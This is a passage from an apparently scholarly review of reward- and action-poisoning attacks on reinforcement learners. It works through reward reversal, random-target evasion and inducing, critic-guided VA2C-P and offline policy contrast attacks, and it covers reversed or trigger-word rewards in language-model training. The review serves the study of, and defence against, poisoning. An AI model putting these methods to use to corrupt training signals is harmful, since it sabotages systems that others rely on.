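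Reversing the rewards requires large changes throughout training. On the left-trap path, the attacker changes 2 to −2 and −10 to 10, a total change of 24 per episode. An attacker who already knew that left-trap was the worst path could install it with a non-target penalty of 18. Suppose the learner has settled on left-trap but still takes the other action 5 per cent of the time in each state. The penalty then changes the rewards by an average of 1.8 per episode, compared with about 23 for reversal. In this example, knowing the bad policy in advance reduces the average change by a factor of nearly 13.

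The attacker can make smaller changes by reporting −r/10 instead of −r. The policies keep the same order, although left-trap now leads by 1.1 instead of 11. The changes total 13.2 per episode and no single change exceeds 11, whereas the non-target penalty must exceed 17. A smaller multiplier reduces the total only slightly further, because the attacker still has to cancel the genuine rewards of 2 and −10, which requires changes totalling 12. It also shrinks the differences between policies. Once these are smaller than the error ε that an efficient learner may leave, the attacker can no longer predict which policy the learner will adopt.

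If the attacker stops, a Q-learner that prefers left-trap immediately receives −10 where it had learned to expect 10, and soon switches to "safe". It may not recover fully, though, because it still has its learned estimate of −9 for going right. It therefore stays on left-safe, worth 3, until it has explored the right-hand side again.

### Reversal in experiments

In an appendix to their 2022 study, Xu and colleagues tested reversal on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with two learning algorithms each. The attacker could make changes of any size, but on only 1 per cent of steps. On Hopper, the learners' best policies scored 3,157 and 3,521, against about 3,500 without an attack. On HalfCheetah, the scores fell by about a fifth, but adding the same amount to rewards at random times did similar damage.

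Xu and colleagues conclude that reversal is inefficient, which is fair for an attacker who can alter only one per cent of training steps. Their test shows little about reversal that continues throughout training. An attacker who alters every step from the start reaches the limit after 6,000 of the 600,000 steps, which left the learner 99 per cent of its training to recover. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker can alter the whole of a fixed dataset. In that setting, complete reversal usually does far more harm than reversing 30 per cent of the rewards.

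Reversal doesn't always require large changes to the rewards. The change is twice the absolute size of the rewards along the learner's path, so it falls to zero if the worst policy earns nothing. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) studies such a case. The learner moves through a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles and receives a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 when it reaches one of the goals, and 0 on every other step. The worst policy never reaches a goal. The attacker knows nothing about the learner and flips the sign of a goal reward with a fixed probability.

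Flipping every goal reward took the fewest flips of any strategy in these experiments. It ruined the learned policies with fewer than 400 flips, because a learner that avoids the goals gives the attacker nothing more to flip. When the attacker flipped only 30 per cent of goal rewards, it needed more than 1,000 flips against the learners that explored most. The attacker also needed more flips when the learner began with entirely random actions and reduced them gradually, because the learner kept reaching goals by chance.

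Researchers have since tried reward reversal on language models. In a common method of training these models on mathematics, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, swapped the two rewards while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Its accuracy fell rapidly. The researchers didn't have to specify which wrong answers the model should give, because almost any wrong answer earned the reward. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement.

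### Reversing only some of the rewards

An attacker could try to save budget by reversing a random fraction p of the rewards, but this changes which path looks best only if p is above 0.5. On average, every path in the example appears to be worth (1 − 2p) times its true value. At p = 0.4, the order is unchanged and right-a still looks best, at 2. At p = 0.75, the order reverses and left-trap looks best, at 4, for an average cost of 18 per episode. Reversing more than half of the rewards costs at least 12 per episode on left-trap.

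*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same turning point for language models. Let J be the share of correct answers that receive the reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. If J is positive, errors in the rewards mainly slow the model's progress. If J is 0, training favours neither correct nor wrong answers overall, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. When each reward is reversed with probability p, J is 1 − 2p, so its sign changes at p = 1/2.

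Experiments agree with this only roughly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards in language-model training. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed, compared with 76 per cent when the rewards were correct. When 50 per cent were reversed, it learned nothing. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30 per cent, where J is still 0.4.

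The Qwen result may also overstate how much reversal a learner can tolerate. Wu and colleagues found signs that the Qwen2.5 models had seen MATH-500 before. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 21 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 4 per cent. Even random rewards raised the mathematical version of Qwen's score on this benchmark. If a model remembers the answers, its score may depend little on its rewards, so an attack can look weaker than it would on new problems.

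In the grid world, too, the attacker could make policies fail by flipping fewer than half of the goal rewards. The threshold was about 40 per cent. Majadas and colleagues attribute this to consecutive flips, which can make the estimated value of heading for a goal negative. The learner then avoids the goal and never collects the genuine rewards that would correct the estimate.

The pattern of the errors can matter more than their frequency. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing a particular word. The model's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent when the word was "python", and levelled off at 64.3 per cent when it was the opening "Certainly". According to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the effect of such errors depends mainly on how often the model shows the rewarded behaviour at the start of training and how well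 that behaviour fits with correct answers. An attacker who wants to do a lot of damage with few changes should therefore tie them to specific behaviour.

### Penalties on randomly chosen actions

The main attacks that Xu and colleagues propose do this without any knowledge of which behaviour is bad. As a baseline they use uniform corruption, in which the attacker changes the reward by a fixed amount at random times, whatever the learner is doing. If the attacker deducts Δ on a fraction κ of steps, the poisoned value of a policy is

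V̂(π) = V(π) − κ·Δ·L(π),

where L(π) is the expected length of an episode. The attack therefore changes only how attractive long episodes are. Xu and colleagues prove that it is trivial in two situations:

- All policies have episodes of the same expected length, as in the two-step example.
- The change favours the episode lengths that good policies already have. This happens if better policies have longer episodes and the attacker adds to the rewards, or if better policies have shorter episodes and the attacker deducts from them.

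Pushing rewards in the opposite direction can work, but it requires a large budget. In Xu and colleagues' CartPole experiments, the attacker could change a reward by at most 5. Even if it deducted 5 on 20 per cent of steps, the highest share tested on any task, the average deduction would be 1, which would only cancel the genuine reward of 1 per step. MountainCar gives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the top. With a limit of 2.5 and the same share of steps, the attacker could add an average of 0.5 per step, so the learner would still lose an average of 0.5 for each step it took.

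The second attack, action evasion, starts from a randomly drawn policy. Whenever the learner takes the action that policy would take, the attacker deducts Δ from the reward. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the deduction applies to every action within a chosen distance. If Δ is large enough, the learner settles on the best policy that never takes a forbidden action. Xu and colleagues illustrate the damage with a maze in which only one direction at each crossroads leads to the exit. If the attacker forbids one random direction at each crossroads, it will probably block at least one correct turn, and the learner will never get out. With ten crossroads and four directions at each, the chance of this is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent.

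In a maze without walls, the same attack does little because the learner can go around. If it is deterred from moving right from one square, it moves up first and then right, and arrives slightly later. For such environments, Xu and colleagues propose action inducing, where the attacker deducts Δ whenever the learner's action *differs* from the randomly drawn policy's. For discrete actions, this is the non-target penalty with a random target. The learner settles on the target policy, which assigns an arbitrary direction to each square, so it usually walks in a circle instead of reaching the exit.

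The theorems for evasion and inducing limit how many steps the attacker alters, in much the same way as for the non-target penalty. If Δ is large enough, actions are discrete and the efficient-learner assumption holds, the attacker alters at most a share (1 − p)·δ + p of the steps on average. Reversal lacks this advantage because the attacker must keep altering the rewards of the actions it wants the learner to take. The theorems guarantee less about the damage. Apart from the small chance p that the learner behaves unpredictably, its value is at most that of the best policy that avoids the forbidden actions after evasion, and at most that of the random target after inducing. Neither bound has to be low, and the attacker doesn't know either beforehand.

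Inducing also uses up the attacker's budget faster than evasion early in training. A new learner that picks among four actions at random takes a forbidden action on a quarter of its steps under evasion, but departs from the target on three quarters of its steps under inducing. If the number of altered steps is strictly limited, an inducing attacker may reach the limit before the learner has adopted the target.

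### Results on eight tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the three attacks on CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar, Acrobot and four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer). They used two variants of deep Q-learning for the tasks with discrete actions and four other algorithms for the robots. In each comparison all attacks had the same limits, and the scores are averages over ten runs. The limit on a single change was generous, at about three to seven times the range of average rewards per step, but the limit on altered steps was tight, at 0.1 to 20 per cent of training.

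Uniform corruption usually had little effect on how well the learners performed. Evasion and inducing usually did serious damage, but which did more depended on the task and the algorithm. Evasion was much stronger on HalfCheetah with DDPG, while inducing was much stronger on MountainCar with one of the deep Q-learners. Both failed on LunarLander with the same type of deep Q-learner. An attacker with no knowledge of the environment can't tell in advance which attack to choose.

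The most detailed figures are for Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward without falling. The table shows the score of the best policy that each of two learning algorithms found during training. Without an attack, both reach about 3,500.

| Largest share of steps altered | SAC: uniform | SAC: evasion | SAC: inducing | TD3: uniform | TD3: evasion | TD3: inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
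| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |

Evasion left both learners with almost no reward when the attacker altered 2 per cent of steps, even though it knew neither the environment nor the algorithm. This is the best evidence that an attacker can sometimes skip the search. Inducing was less reliable, and both learners did better when the attacker could alter 2 per cent of steps than when it could alter 1 per cent. Chance may explain part of this, since the targets were random and there were only ten runs.

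Xu and colleagues also compared evasion with Sun and colleagues' attack on the Swimmer task. In this comparison, the attacker knew the type of algorithm but not its parameters, and both attacks followed Sun and colleagues' budget rules. The learner earned an average of 30.1 per episode without an attack, 25.5 under Sun and colleagues' attack and 14.8 under evasion with a random policy. Evasion took 136 seconds to compute, while Sun and colleagues' attack took 7,050 seconds. The comparison covers only one task and one algorithm, and the learner was weak even without an attack, since the same algorithm did much better on this task in the main experiments.

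When Xu and colleagues replaced the random policy with better ones, evasion became stronger. Forbidding the actions of a moderately good policy cut the Swimmer learner's average to 7.1, and forbidding those of an expert policy cut it to −2.2. The expert policy also made evasion stronger in most of their other tests. Some knowledge of the environment therefore still helps, but for evasion the attacker needs to know a good policy, which is often easier to get than a bad one, for instance from an earlier version of the same system.

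### What a random target achieves in the example

A randomly drawn policy in the two-step example follows each of the four paths with equal probability. If the attacker can install any of them, the learner's expected true value is

(3 − 8 + 10 + 9)/4 = 3.5.

This average is well below the 10 the learner would earn without an attack, but outcomes vary widely. In half of the draws, the target is right-a or right-b and the learner still earns at least 9. Only a quarter of draws produce left-trap, which reversal produces every time. Evasion gives the same odds because each state has only two actions, so forbidding one means requiring the other.

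The figure of 3.5 also depends on the attacker being able to deduct more than 18, which is enough to install left-trap whatever the target action at R is. With a limit of 10, the attack fails whenever left-trap is drawn, and the learner earns 9 or 10. The expected value then rises to 7.875, so the random target reduces the learner's reward by only about a fifth.

Knowing the best path improves the attacker's odds considerably. Suppose the attacker has watched a competent learner and knows only that it goes right and chooses a. The attacker forbids both actions, along with one action chosen at random at L, which it has never seen the learner visit. If the attacker's limit is high enough, the learner goes left and ends up with 3 or −8, for an average of −2.5. Such observations are poor for finding the worst policy, but they are enough for evasion here. In a larger environment, though, the learner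 might have another route worth nearly as much as the blocked one.

If the first target turns out well for the learner, the attacker could draw another. It sees the genuine rewards, so it can tell how much damage each target does once the learner follows it. In the example, it would need four draws on average to draw left-trap. But this is again a search, and it is slow because the attacker has to steer the learner to each candidate before judging it.

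### Rare and common bad policies

A randomly chosen target policy will probably work when most policies are bad. Suppose an environment has ten steps with four actions at each, and exactly one of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible action sequences earns 1 while the rest earn 0. A learner that follows a random target will almost certainly earn 0. The target is also easy to install. If it differs from the successful sequence at seven of the ten steps, a penalty above 1/7 at each of those steps makes the successful sequence look worse than the target.

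Now suppose that one sequence earns −1 and all the others earn 0. A random target has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being that sequence, so the attacker would need about 727,000 draws for an even chance of finding it. Even an attacker who knew the sequence would need a penalty above 1, because the learner could avoid the loss by departing from the sequence once. The attacker therefore has to search here, but not in the first environment, which differs only in the sign of that one reward.

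The standard test tasks mostly resemble the first environment. Few ways of moving Hopper's leg keep it upright and moving forward, so an arbitrary restriction or target usually makes the robot fall over. The strong results for evasion and inducing are therefore evidence about tasks in which few policies succeed. We can infer little from them about systems that do tolerably well under most policies and very badly under a few. For example, an attacker who chose a random target would do little harm to a film service whose users would watch nearly anything but would cancel after one specific series of recommendations.

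A directed search can do much better than random draws if partial progress is visible. Suppose the state shows whether the actions so far match the disastrous sequence. A searcher can then keep the actions it has found and try the four options for the next step one by one, which takes at most 40 episodes in total. A learner that acts completely at random completes the sequence only about once in a million episodes, even though its progress is just as visible.

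An attacker who only watches can't choose the learner's actions, so its data depends on what the learner happens to try. For tasks that run indefinitely and are judged by average reward per step, Xiao and colleagues proved that in the worst case no finite amount of data from a policy fixed in advance is enough to find a good policy. By symmetry, no finite amount is enough to find a bad one.

Reversal helps the attacker with a rare disaster only if the learner explores well. The reversed rewards are 1 for the disastrous sequence and 0 for everything else, so the learner gets no hint of the sequence until it has completed it once. A learner that deliberately seeks out unfamiliar states could find the sequence within dozens of episodes and would then repeat it. One that only occasionally acts at random could train for hundreds of thousands of episodes without completing it. During that time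 every reward would be 0, so reversal would change no rewards and do no damage.

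## How do attacks search for a bad policy, and what does the search gain?

Reversed rewards and random targets both tend to fail when harmful policies are rare and the learner seldom finds one by chance, so the attacker has to search for one. It can make the learner slightly worse with each update, look for a bad policy in a fixed dataset before altering the data, or explore the environment by overriding the learner's actions.

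### Lowering the reward one update at a time

In 2020, Sun and colleagues designed Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P), which attacks policy-gradient learners. These learners collect a batch of experience, update the policy on it, and collect a new batch. The attacker sees each batch before the learner does and can alter it or pass it on unchanged.

The design starts from an optimisation problem with two levels. On the lower level, the learner uses the batch it receives to move to a policy that scores well on its own objective. On the upper level, the attacker chooses altered batches so that the resulting policies earn as little as possible. At iteration k, the attacker would like to minimise

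λₖ·V(πₖ₊₁) + λₖ₊₁·V(πₖ₊₂) + …

up to the last iteration, where the weights λ express how much it cares about each future policy. It may alter at most C batches in total, and the change to any one batch may not exceed a limit ε.

The attacker can't solve this problem directly. The later batches don't exist yet, and their contents will depend on what the attacker changes now. Choosing which C batches to alter resembles a selection problem that is NP-hard in general. The attacker also has to minimise a quantity that depends on the learner's maximisation, which is difficult even with all the data.

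Sun and colleagues therefore treat "when to attack" and "how to attack" as separate decisions. To decide how, the attacker looks only one update ahead and alters the current batch to minimise V(πₖ₊₁). These greedy choices stay within the original limits, but they may not do the most damage over all of training. For deterministic environments, Sun and colleagues prove that the greedy choices can be the best sequence only if the change that lowers the next policy's value also points in the direction that lowers the values of later policies. The attacker can check this only once the later batches exist.

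In VA2C-P, the attacker pushes the learner from its current policy towards lower reward, without ever working out which policy is worst. It therefore searches for a bad policy and steers the learner at the same time, unlike the two-stage attack in Sun and colleagues' argument about difficulty.

A downhill search can stop at a policy that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Suppose that in the two-step example "safe" earned 15 instead of 1. Left-safe would then be worth 17, the most of any path, and left-trap still −8. If the learner takes the trap at L 5 per cent of the time, going left is worth 15.75 on average, more than the 9 or 10 on the right. The attacker therefore pushes the learner to the right and, at L, towards the trap. Going left becomes worse than right-a only when the learner takes the trap more than 28 per cent of the time. If the learner has turned right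 before then, L no longer appears in the data and the attack settles on right-b, which is worth 9.

### A critic trained on the genuine rewards

To lower V(πₖ₊₁), the attacker needs to estimate the value of a policy that nobody has run. Weighting whole episodes gives very noisy estimates when there are few episodes. Sun and colleagues instead give the attacker an adversarial critic, a neural network that estimates the future reward the learner can expect from each state under its current policy. Many policy-gradient learners have their own critic, but it trains on the altered rewards and may be badly wrong. The attacker trains its critic on the genuine rewards in each batch before changing them.

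The attacker then tries to minimise the average, over all the steps in the batch, of

[π̌(a|s) / πₖ(a|s)] × [G(s, a) − Ṽ(s)].

Here πₖ is the current policy, π̌ is the policy that the altered batch would produce, G is the discounted genuine reward that followed the action, and Ṽ is the critic's estimate for the state. The first factor is above 1 if the new policy would take the action more often, and the second is negative if the action turned out worse than usual. The attacker lowers the average by making the worse-than-usual actions more likely.

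Each step has only one ratio, so the weights stay moderate as long as the new policy is close to the old one. But the estimate ignores how the new policy would change the states the learner visits, so it is misleading unless the update is small.

In the original two-step example, suppose a learner goes left 20 per cent of the time, chooses the trap in 10 per cent of its visits to L, and chooses a in 90 per cent of its visits to R. Its average total reward is 8.3. Episodes that go left average 1.9 and those that go right average 9.9, so a well-trained critic rates "left" 6.4 below the learner's average, even though "left" earns 2 immediately and "right" earns nothing. At L, it rates the trap 9.9 below the average from that state. The critic therefore accounts for later rewards as well as immediate ones, but it can't make up for missing data. If the learner never takes the trap, no batch contains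 the −10, and the attacker has no reason to push the learner towards it.

The attacker must still find false rewards that will produce the desired update. For the simplest policy-gradient method, the attacker can use calculus to find how each reward affects the new policy. For more complicated learners, the attacker adds a small amount to one reward, simulates the learner's update, and notes how the estimated value changes. It repeats this for every reward in the batch, adjusts them all in the harmful direction, and scales the changes back if they exceed ε. A batch of 80 steps needs 80 simulated updates for each adjustment, which probably explains why the attack took far longer to compute than action evasion in the 2022 comparison by Xu and colleagues.

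For rewards, ε limits the root-mean-square change across the batch, so the attacker can change a few rewards by much more than ε. With ε = 0.1 and 80 steps, the attacker could change every reward by 0.1 or a single reward by 0.89.

### Choosing which updates to attack

Sun and colleagues decide when to attack by measuring how easily they can disturb each policy update. An update's *stability radius* is the smallest amount of tampering that can shift the new policy's action probabilities in some state by more than δ from those the genuine batch would have produced. Updates with a small radius are vulnerable because a little tampering can cause such a shift.

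They also prove a limit on the damage from tampering below this radius. In slightly simplified form, the loss in true value is at most

4δ²γM/(1 − γ)² + 2δM/(1 − γ),

where M is the largest difference between the value of a single action and the policy's value in the same state. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in their experiments, and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 6M. A shift of one percentage point in the action probabilities could therefore in principle cost several times as much as the most consequential single action, because the learner repeats the altered behaviour throughout a long episode.

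At each iteration, the attacker finds the most harmful change within ε, simulates the update with and without it, and measures how far apart the two resulting policies are. It never calculates the radius itself. It attacks if the distance between the policies ranks high enough among those seen so far, and the required rank depends on the remaining budget. For example, suppose the attacker may alter 100 of 1,000 batches and has altered 40 of the first 400. It can alter 60 of the remaining 600, so it attacks when the distance is in the top 10 per cent.

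This ranking favours updates that change the policy a lot, which aren't always the ones where the learner loses most. Sun and colleagues justify the ranking by assuming that M doesn't change drastically during training.

All these simulations require a copy of the learner. A white-box attacker copies the learner's parameters at every iteration. A black-box attacker, who in this study still knows the type of algorithm, uses that algorithm to train an imitation of the learner on the same batches it passes to the learner, altered or not. The imitation may start from different parameters, so its predictions can be wrong. Sun and colleagues rely on earlier findings that an attack designed against one model often works on another. In their test, the black-box attack still worked but did less damage than the white-box version.

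### What VA2C-P achieved

The experiments covered four learning algorithms (vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO) and five environments (CartPole, LunarLander, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah), with results averaged over ten random seeds. Vanilla policy gradient and PPO trained for 1,000 episodes, with an update after each one. A2C and ACKTR trained for 80,000 steps in batches of 80, also for 1,000 updates. The runs were short and the networks were small. Xu and colleagues later trained learners on simulated robots for 600,000 steps.

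Sun and colleagues compared VA2C-P with no attack, a random attacker, and a simplified version of VA2C-P. The random attacker picked its iterations at random and changed the rewards by ε in an arbitrary direction. The simplified version also picked its iterations at random, but it used the critic. Both versions of VA2C-P reduced the learner's reward more than the random attacker, which sometimes helped the learner. Choosing the iterations by vulnerability improved the attack further in almost all cases. In demonstration runs with A2C on Hopper, VA2C-P stopped the robot from hopping forward, while random tampering under the same budget had almost no visible effect.

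In one test, an attacker did even better when it could alter states, actions or rewards and chose whichever was most vulnerable at each iteration. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to SAC, which trains on stored experience instead of fresh batches. They found that reward dropped significantly when the attacker could alter the samples drawn at each step.

Random changes in arbitrary directions are a weak baseline because they don't consistently discourage any particular behaviour. A random policy is a stronger baseline because it restricts the learner consistently, even if arbitrarily. On one task, Swimmer, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that evasion with a random policy reduced the learner's reward more than Sun and colleagues' critic-guided attack did.

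For the targeted goal, the attacker replaces the critic's estimate with the distance to the target policy, which it can calculate directly. In the "always going to the right" tests on CartPole and LunarLander, VA2C-P led the learner to the target whether the attacker altered states, actions or rewards. Sun and colleagues compared it with an attack adapted from a method for deep Q-learners, which altered each observed state to make the target action more likely. That attack mostly failed, even with much larger changes and full knowledge of the learner's parameters. Sun and colleagues explain that a policy-gradient learner usually chooses at random among its actions, so if the attack raises the target action's probability to 0.51, the learner still takes other actions 49 per cent of the time.

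These experiments don't show which goal is harder to achieve, because Sun and colleagues measured the untargeted attack by lost reward and the targeted attack by the share of target actions. The two measures can't be converted into each other.

More recent evidence on trained attackers is also mixed. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained attackers to lower the learner's reward in a small grid world and compared them with a uniformly random attack. In one setting, a Q-learner earned about 266 both without an attack and under the random attack. It earned 264 under an attacker trained against it for five rounds, which is well within the margin of error. Under an attacker trained for 300 rounds against the paper's transformer learner, the Q-learner earned 280, more than it did without an attack. In another setting, an attacker trained in the same way for 300 rounds cut the Q-learner's reward from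 226 to 198, while the random attack and the five-round attacker again had no clear effect. A long search can therefore make an attack more effective, but an attack trained against one learner may raise another's reward.

### Searching a private copy of the data

An attacker who holds the learner's whole dataset can search for a bad policy beforehand and in private. Xu and colleagues (2024) study this setting in offline learning and propose the policy contrast attack. Their attacker may alter the rewards in the dataset, within per-step and total budgets, but does not know the learner's algorithm and knows only what can be learned from the data about the environment.

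To find a bad policy, the attacker reverses every reward in its own copy of the data and trains on the result. Xu and colleagues assume that an efficient offline learner finds a policy within δ of the best one that the data cover. With reversed rewards, the same learner therefore finds a policy within δ of the worst one covered. The attacker doesn't give the reversed copy to the learner under attack, so this search uses none of the budget. The search won't find worse policies that the data don't cover.

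Steering is harder here than in online learning. An online attacker can discourage good actions early, so that the learner gathers little evidence about them. A fixed dataset keeps its records of good behaviour whatever happens to the rewards, and offline algorithms are designed to stay close to recorded behaviour. To install a bad policy π₁ reliably, the attacker must make it look better than every good policy π₂ by more than δ. With V̂ for poisoned value, this requires

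[V̂(π₁) − V(π₁)] + [V(π₂) − V̂(π₂)] > V(π₂) − V(π₁) + δ.

The attacker can raise the apparent value of the bad policy, lower that of the good ones, or do both. The policy contrast attack does both, so the attacker also has to find good policies:

1. Train on the genuine rewards to get a first good policy.
2. In a working copy, give a low reward to every recorded action that is close to what this policy would do.
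3. Train again on the working copy, which now favours a different policy.
4. Repeat until there are enough good policies. Xu and colleagues used five.

The attacker then alters the real dataset. A recorded action close to the one the bad policy would take gets a bonus, which is largest for an exact match and shrinks to zero at a chosen distance. Any other recorded action that is close to one a good policy would take gets a fixed low reward.

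Xu and colleagues present a proof that any policy outside the good set is worth at most slightly more than the last good policy found, but the proof covers only policies that differ from every member of the set in every state. It doesn't cover a policy that follows one good policy in some states and another in the rest, and such a policy could still score well after the attack.

### What the private search gained

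Xu and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. In the table, "medium" data come from one moderately skilled policy, "mixed" data from a moderate and an expert policy, and "replay" data from the stored experience of a moderate policy. The learner used TD3-BC, IQL or CQL, and the attacker always trained with a different algorithm. The two random-policy attacks, "random policy invert" and "random policy promote", adapt Xu and colleagues' online attacks from 2022. Scores are for the policy at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

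| Dataset and learner | No attack | Policy contrast | Random policy, invert | Random policy, promote | 30% of rewards reversed | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah mixed, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 76.2 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 13.1 |
| Hopper mixed, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 82.1 | 97.4 | 88.2 | 99.8 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah replay, IQL | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.9 | 1.7 | 43.5 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D medium, CQL | 81.8 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 67.7 |
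| Walker2D replay, IQL | 80.2 | 31.9 | 37.5 | 60.2 | 78.7 | −0.2 |
| Hopper replay, CQL | 85.2 | 30.3 | 19.2 | 86.1 | 25.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 488.4 | 331.4 | 359.4 | 402.6 | 414.3 | 99.3 |

With the same budgets, the policy contrast attack cut the total score by 32 per cent, the two random-policy attacks cut it by 26 and 18 per cent, and reversing 30 per cent of the rewards cut it by 15 per cent. Reversing every reward cut the total by 80 per cent but needed more than three times as much tampering.

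A random policy did more damage than the policy contrast attack's search on two of the six datasets. On HalfCheetah replay, promoting a random policy left the learner with a score of 1.7, compared with 37.8 under the policy contrast attack. On Hopper replay, the "invert" attack left a score of 19.2, compared with 30.3, and even random reversal did more damage than the policy contrast attack. On the other four datasets, the policy contrast attack did the most damage, but by only 4 to 6 points over the next best attack.

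If an attacker could always pick the better of the two random-policy attacks for each dataset, the total would be 305.4, lower than with the search. But the attacker can't know in advance which is better, and the wrong one may do little or no damage. Promoting a random policy had no harmful effect on Hopper replay, and the "invert" attack barely changed the score on HalfCheetah replay. The policy contrast attack reduced the score by at least a tenth on every dataset. In these experiments, the search mainly made the attack more reliable.

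The last column suggests that finding a bad policy wasn't the main difficulty. Training on fully reversed rewards produced policies with a combined score of 99.3, and the attacker finds its bad policies in the same way, though with a different algorithm. Most of the gap between 99.3 and 331.4 is therefore probably due to the attacker failing to steer the learner towards the bad policy. Walker2D medium is an exception, since the learner still scored 67.7 under full reversal. A single policy generated all the data in that set, so the data may not cover any very bad behaviour.

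Further tests support this reading. The attack was weaker when Xu and colleagues only rewarded the bad policy or only penalised the good ones. They suggest that five good policies don't cover everything that scores well, and that a learner may fail to find the bad policy while good ones remain attractive. Varying the number of good policies from 3 to 15 made little difference. A larger total budget increased the damage. A smaller per-step budget also slightly improved the attack, because the same total could then affect more of the data. On the Hopper mixed data, the attack harmed all four algorithms tested, although AWAC did much better than the others.

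*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, presents the attack as a remedy for earlier methods that didn't directly alter the rewards in static datasets. But random reversal already altered those rewards directly, and researchers had been using it to test the robustness of offline learners.

### Finding a bad action in each state

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* groups Sun and colleagues' attack with one by Liu and Lai because both attackers must learn from interaction, but they have to learn different things. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Liu and Lai give the attacker a target policy from the start. The attacker can replace the learner's actions but can't change its rewards, so it needs a bad action in each state to use as a punishment.

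An attacker who knows the environment does nothing when the learner takes the target action. When the learner takes any other action, the attacker secretly replaces it with the one that would yield the lowest total reward if the target policy were followed afterwards. The learner associates the poor result with the action it chose, and comes to prefer the target action.

This works only if every state has an action that is worse than the target's. In the two-step example, the attacker can't install right-b this way. When the learner chooses a at R, the attacker has nothing worse than b to substitute, so a and b look equally good. With only two actions per state, the target action must be the better one everywhere, so the target must be an optimal policy. With more actions the attacker has more choice, but the worst policy is always excluded. A reward minimiser with only this power would have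 to choose a less harmful policy or override target actions as well.

Liu and Lai also consider an attack that swaps the optimal action and the target action. The target policy then looks optimal to the learner, but the environment receives the optimal action whenever the learner chooses the target action. The attacker has to intervene on nearly every step, and the learner's reward during training doesn't fall.

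An attacker that doesn't know the environment has to discover the bad actions during the attack. In Liu and Lai's method, LCB-H, the attacker still leaves target actions alone. When the learner picks any other action, the attacker changes it to the target action with probability 1 − 1/H and to a suspected bad action with probability 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

Most of the resulting data come from the target policy, which solves the problem of importance weights that grow out of control. To estimate what follows an action, the attacker multiplies together one factor for each later step:

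- 1 if the learner took the target action itself
- H/(H − 1) if the attacker substituted the target action
- 0 if the attacker substituted a suspected bad action

The product never exceeds e (about 2.72), however long the episode is. By comparison, in the two-step example, the attacker who passively watched an exploring learner had to give a single left-trap episode a weight of 400.

The attacker's suspected bad action is the one with the smallest lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks as data accumulate, so the attacker begins with actions it has never tried and gradually settles on the worst one.

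Liu and Lai's bound on the number of altered actions has one term for the learner's own slow learning and a separate one for this search:

307·S·A·H⁴·log(2SAT/p) / gap².

T is the number of training steps, and "gap" is the smallest difference, across all states, between following the target policy and first taking the worst action. The whole bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4p. The search term grows with the logarithm of T, so it becomes a negligible share of training as T increases.

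According to the bound, the search can take a very long time. Liu and Lai simulated an environment with ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes, and trained three standard algorithms in it for a billion episodes each. Average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the gap was at most 0.6 and the search term exceeds 11 billion, more than the 10 billion steps of training. The measured cost was far lower than the bound suggests, growing roughly with the logarithm of training time and nearly matching the cost of the equivalent attack with full knowledge of the environment. The target was a random policy that never took the worst action.

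### Exploring for a target before attacking

Neither version of the 2021 attack provides a way to choose which policy to install. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) addresses this problem for several learners that share an environment and seek an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no learner gains by deviating alone. The attacker can alter both actions and rewards, and each learner's unaltered reward lies between 0 and 1.

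They distinguish a "gray-box" attacker, who has a target policy but doesn't know the environment, from a "black-box" attacker, who has only its own reward function. To harm a particular learner, the black-box attacker can set its own reward to 1 minus that learner's. It then has to find the policy that earns this reward. Of the attacks discussed here, this comes closest to Sun and colleagues' description of finding the worst way first and then leading the learner to it.

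During the attack's exploration phase, which lasts τ episodes, the attacker overrides every action with its own choice and reports a reward of 1 to every learner on every step, regardless of what happened. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of what each choice is worth to it, and explores by following the policy with the highest upper estimate. At the end of the phase, it selects the policy for which the two estimates were closest together. The limits on passive data don't apply because the attacker chooses all the actions.

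In the attack phase, the attacker uses this policy as the target. Whenever a learner chooses a different action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0, as in the combined attack that Rangi and colleagues studied for single learners. A gray-box attacker can start with this phase.

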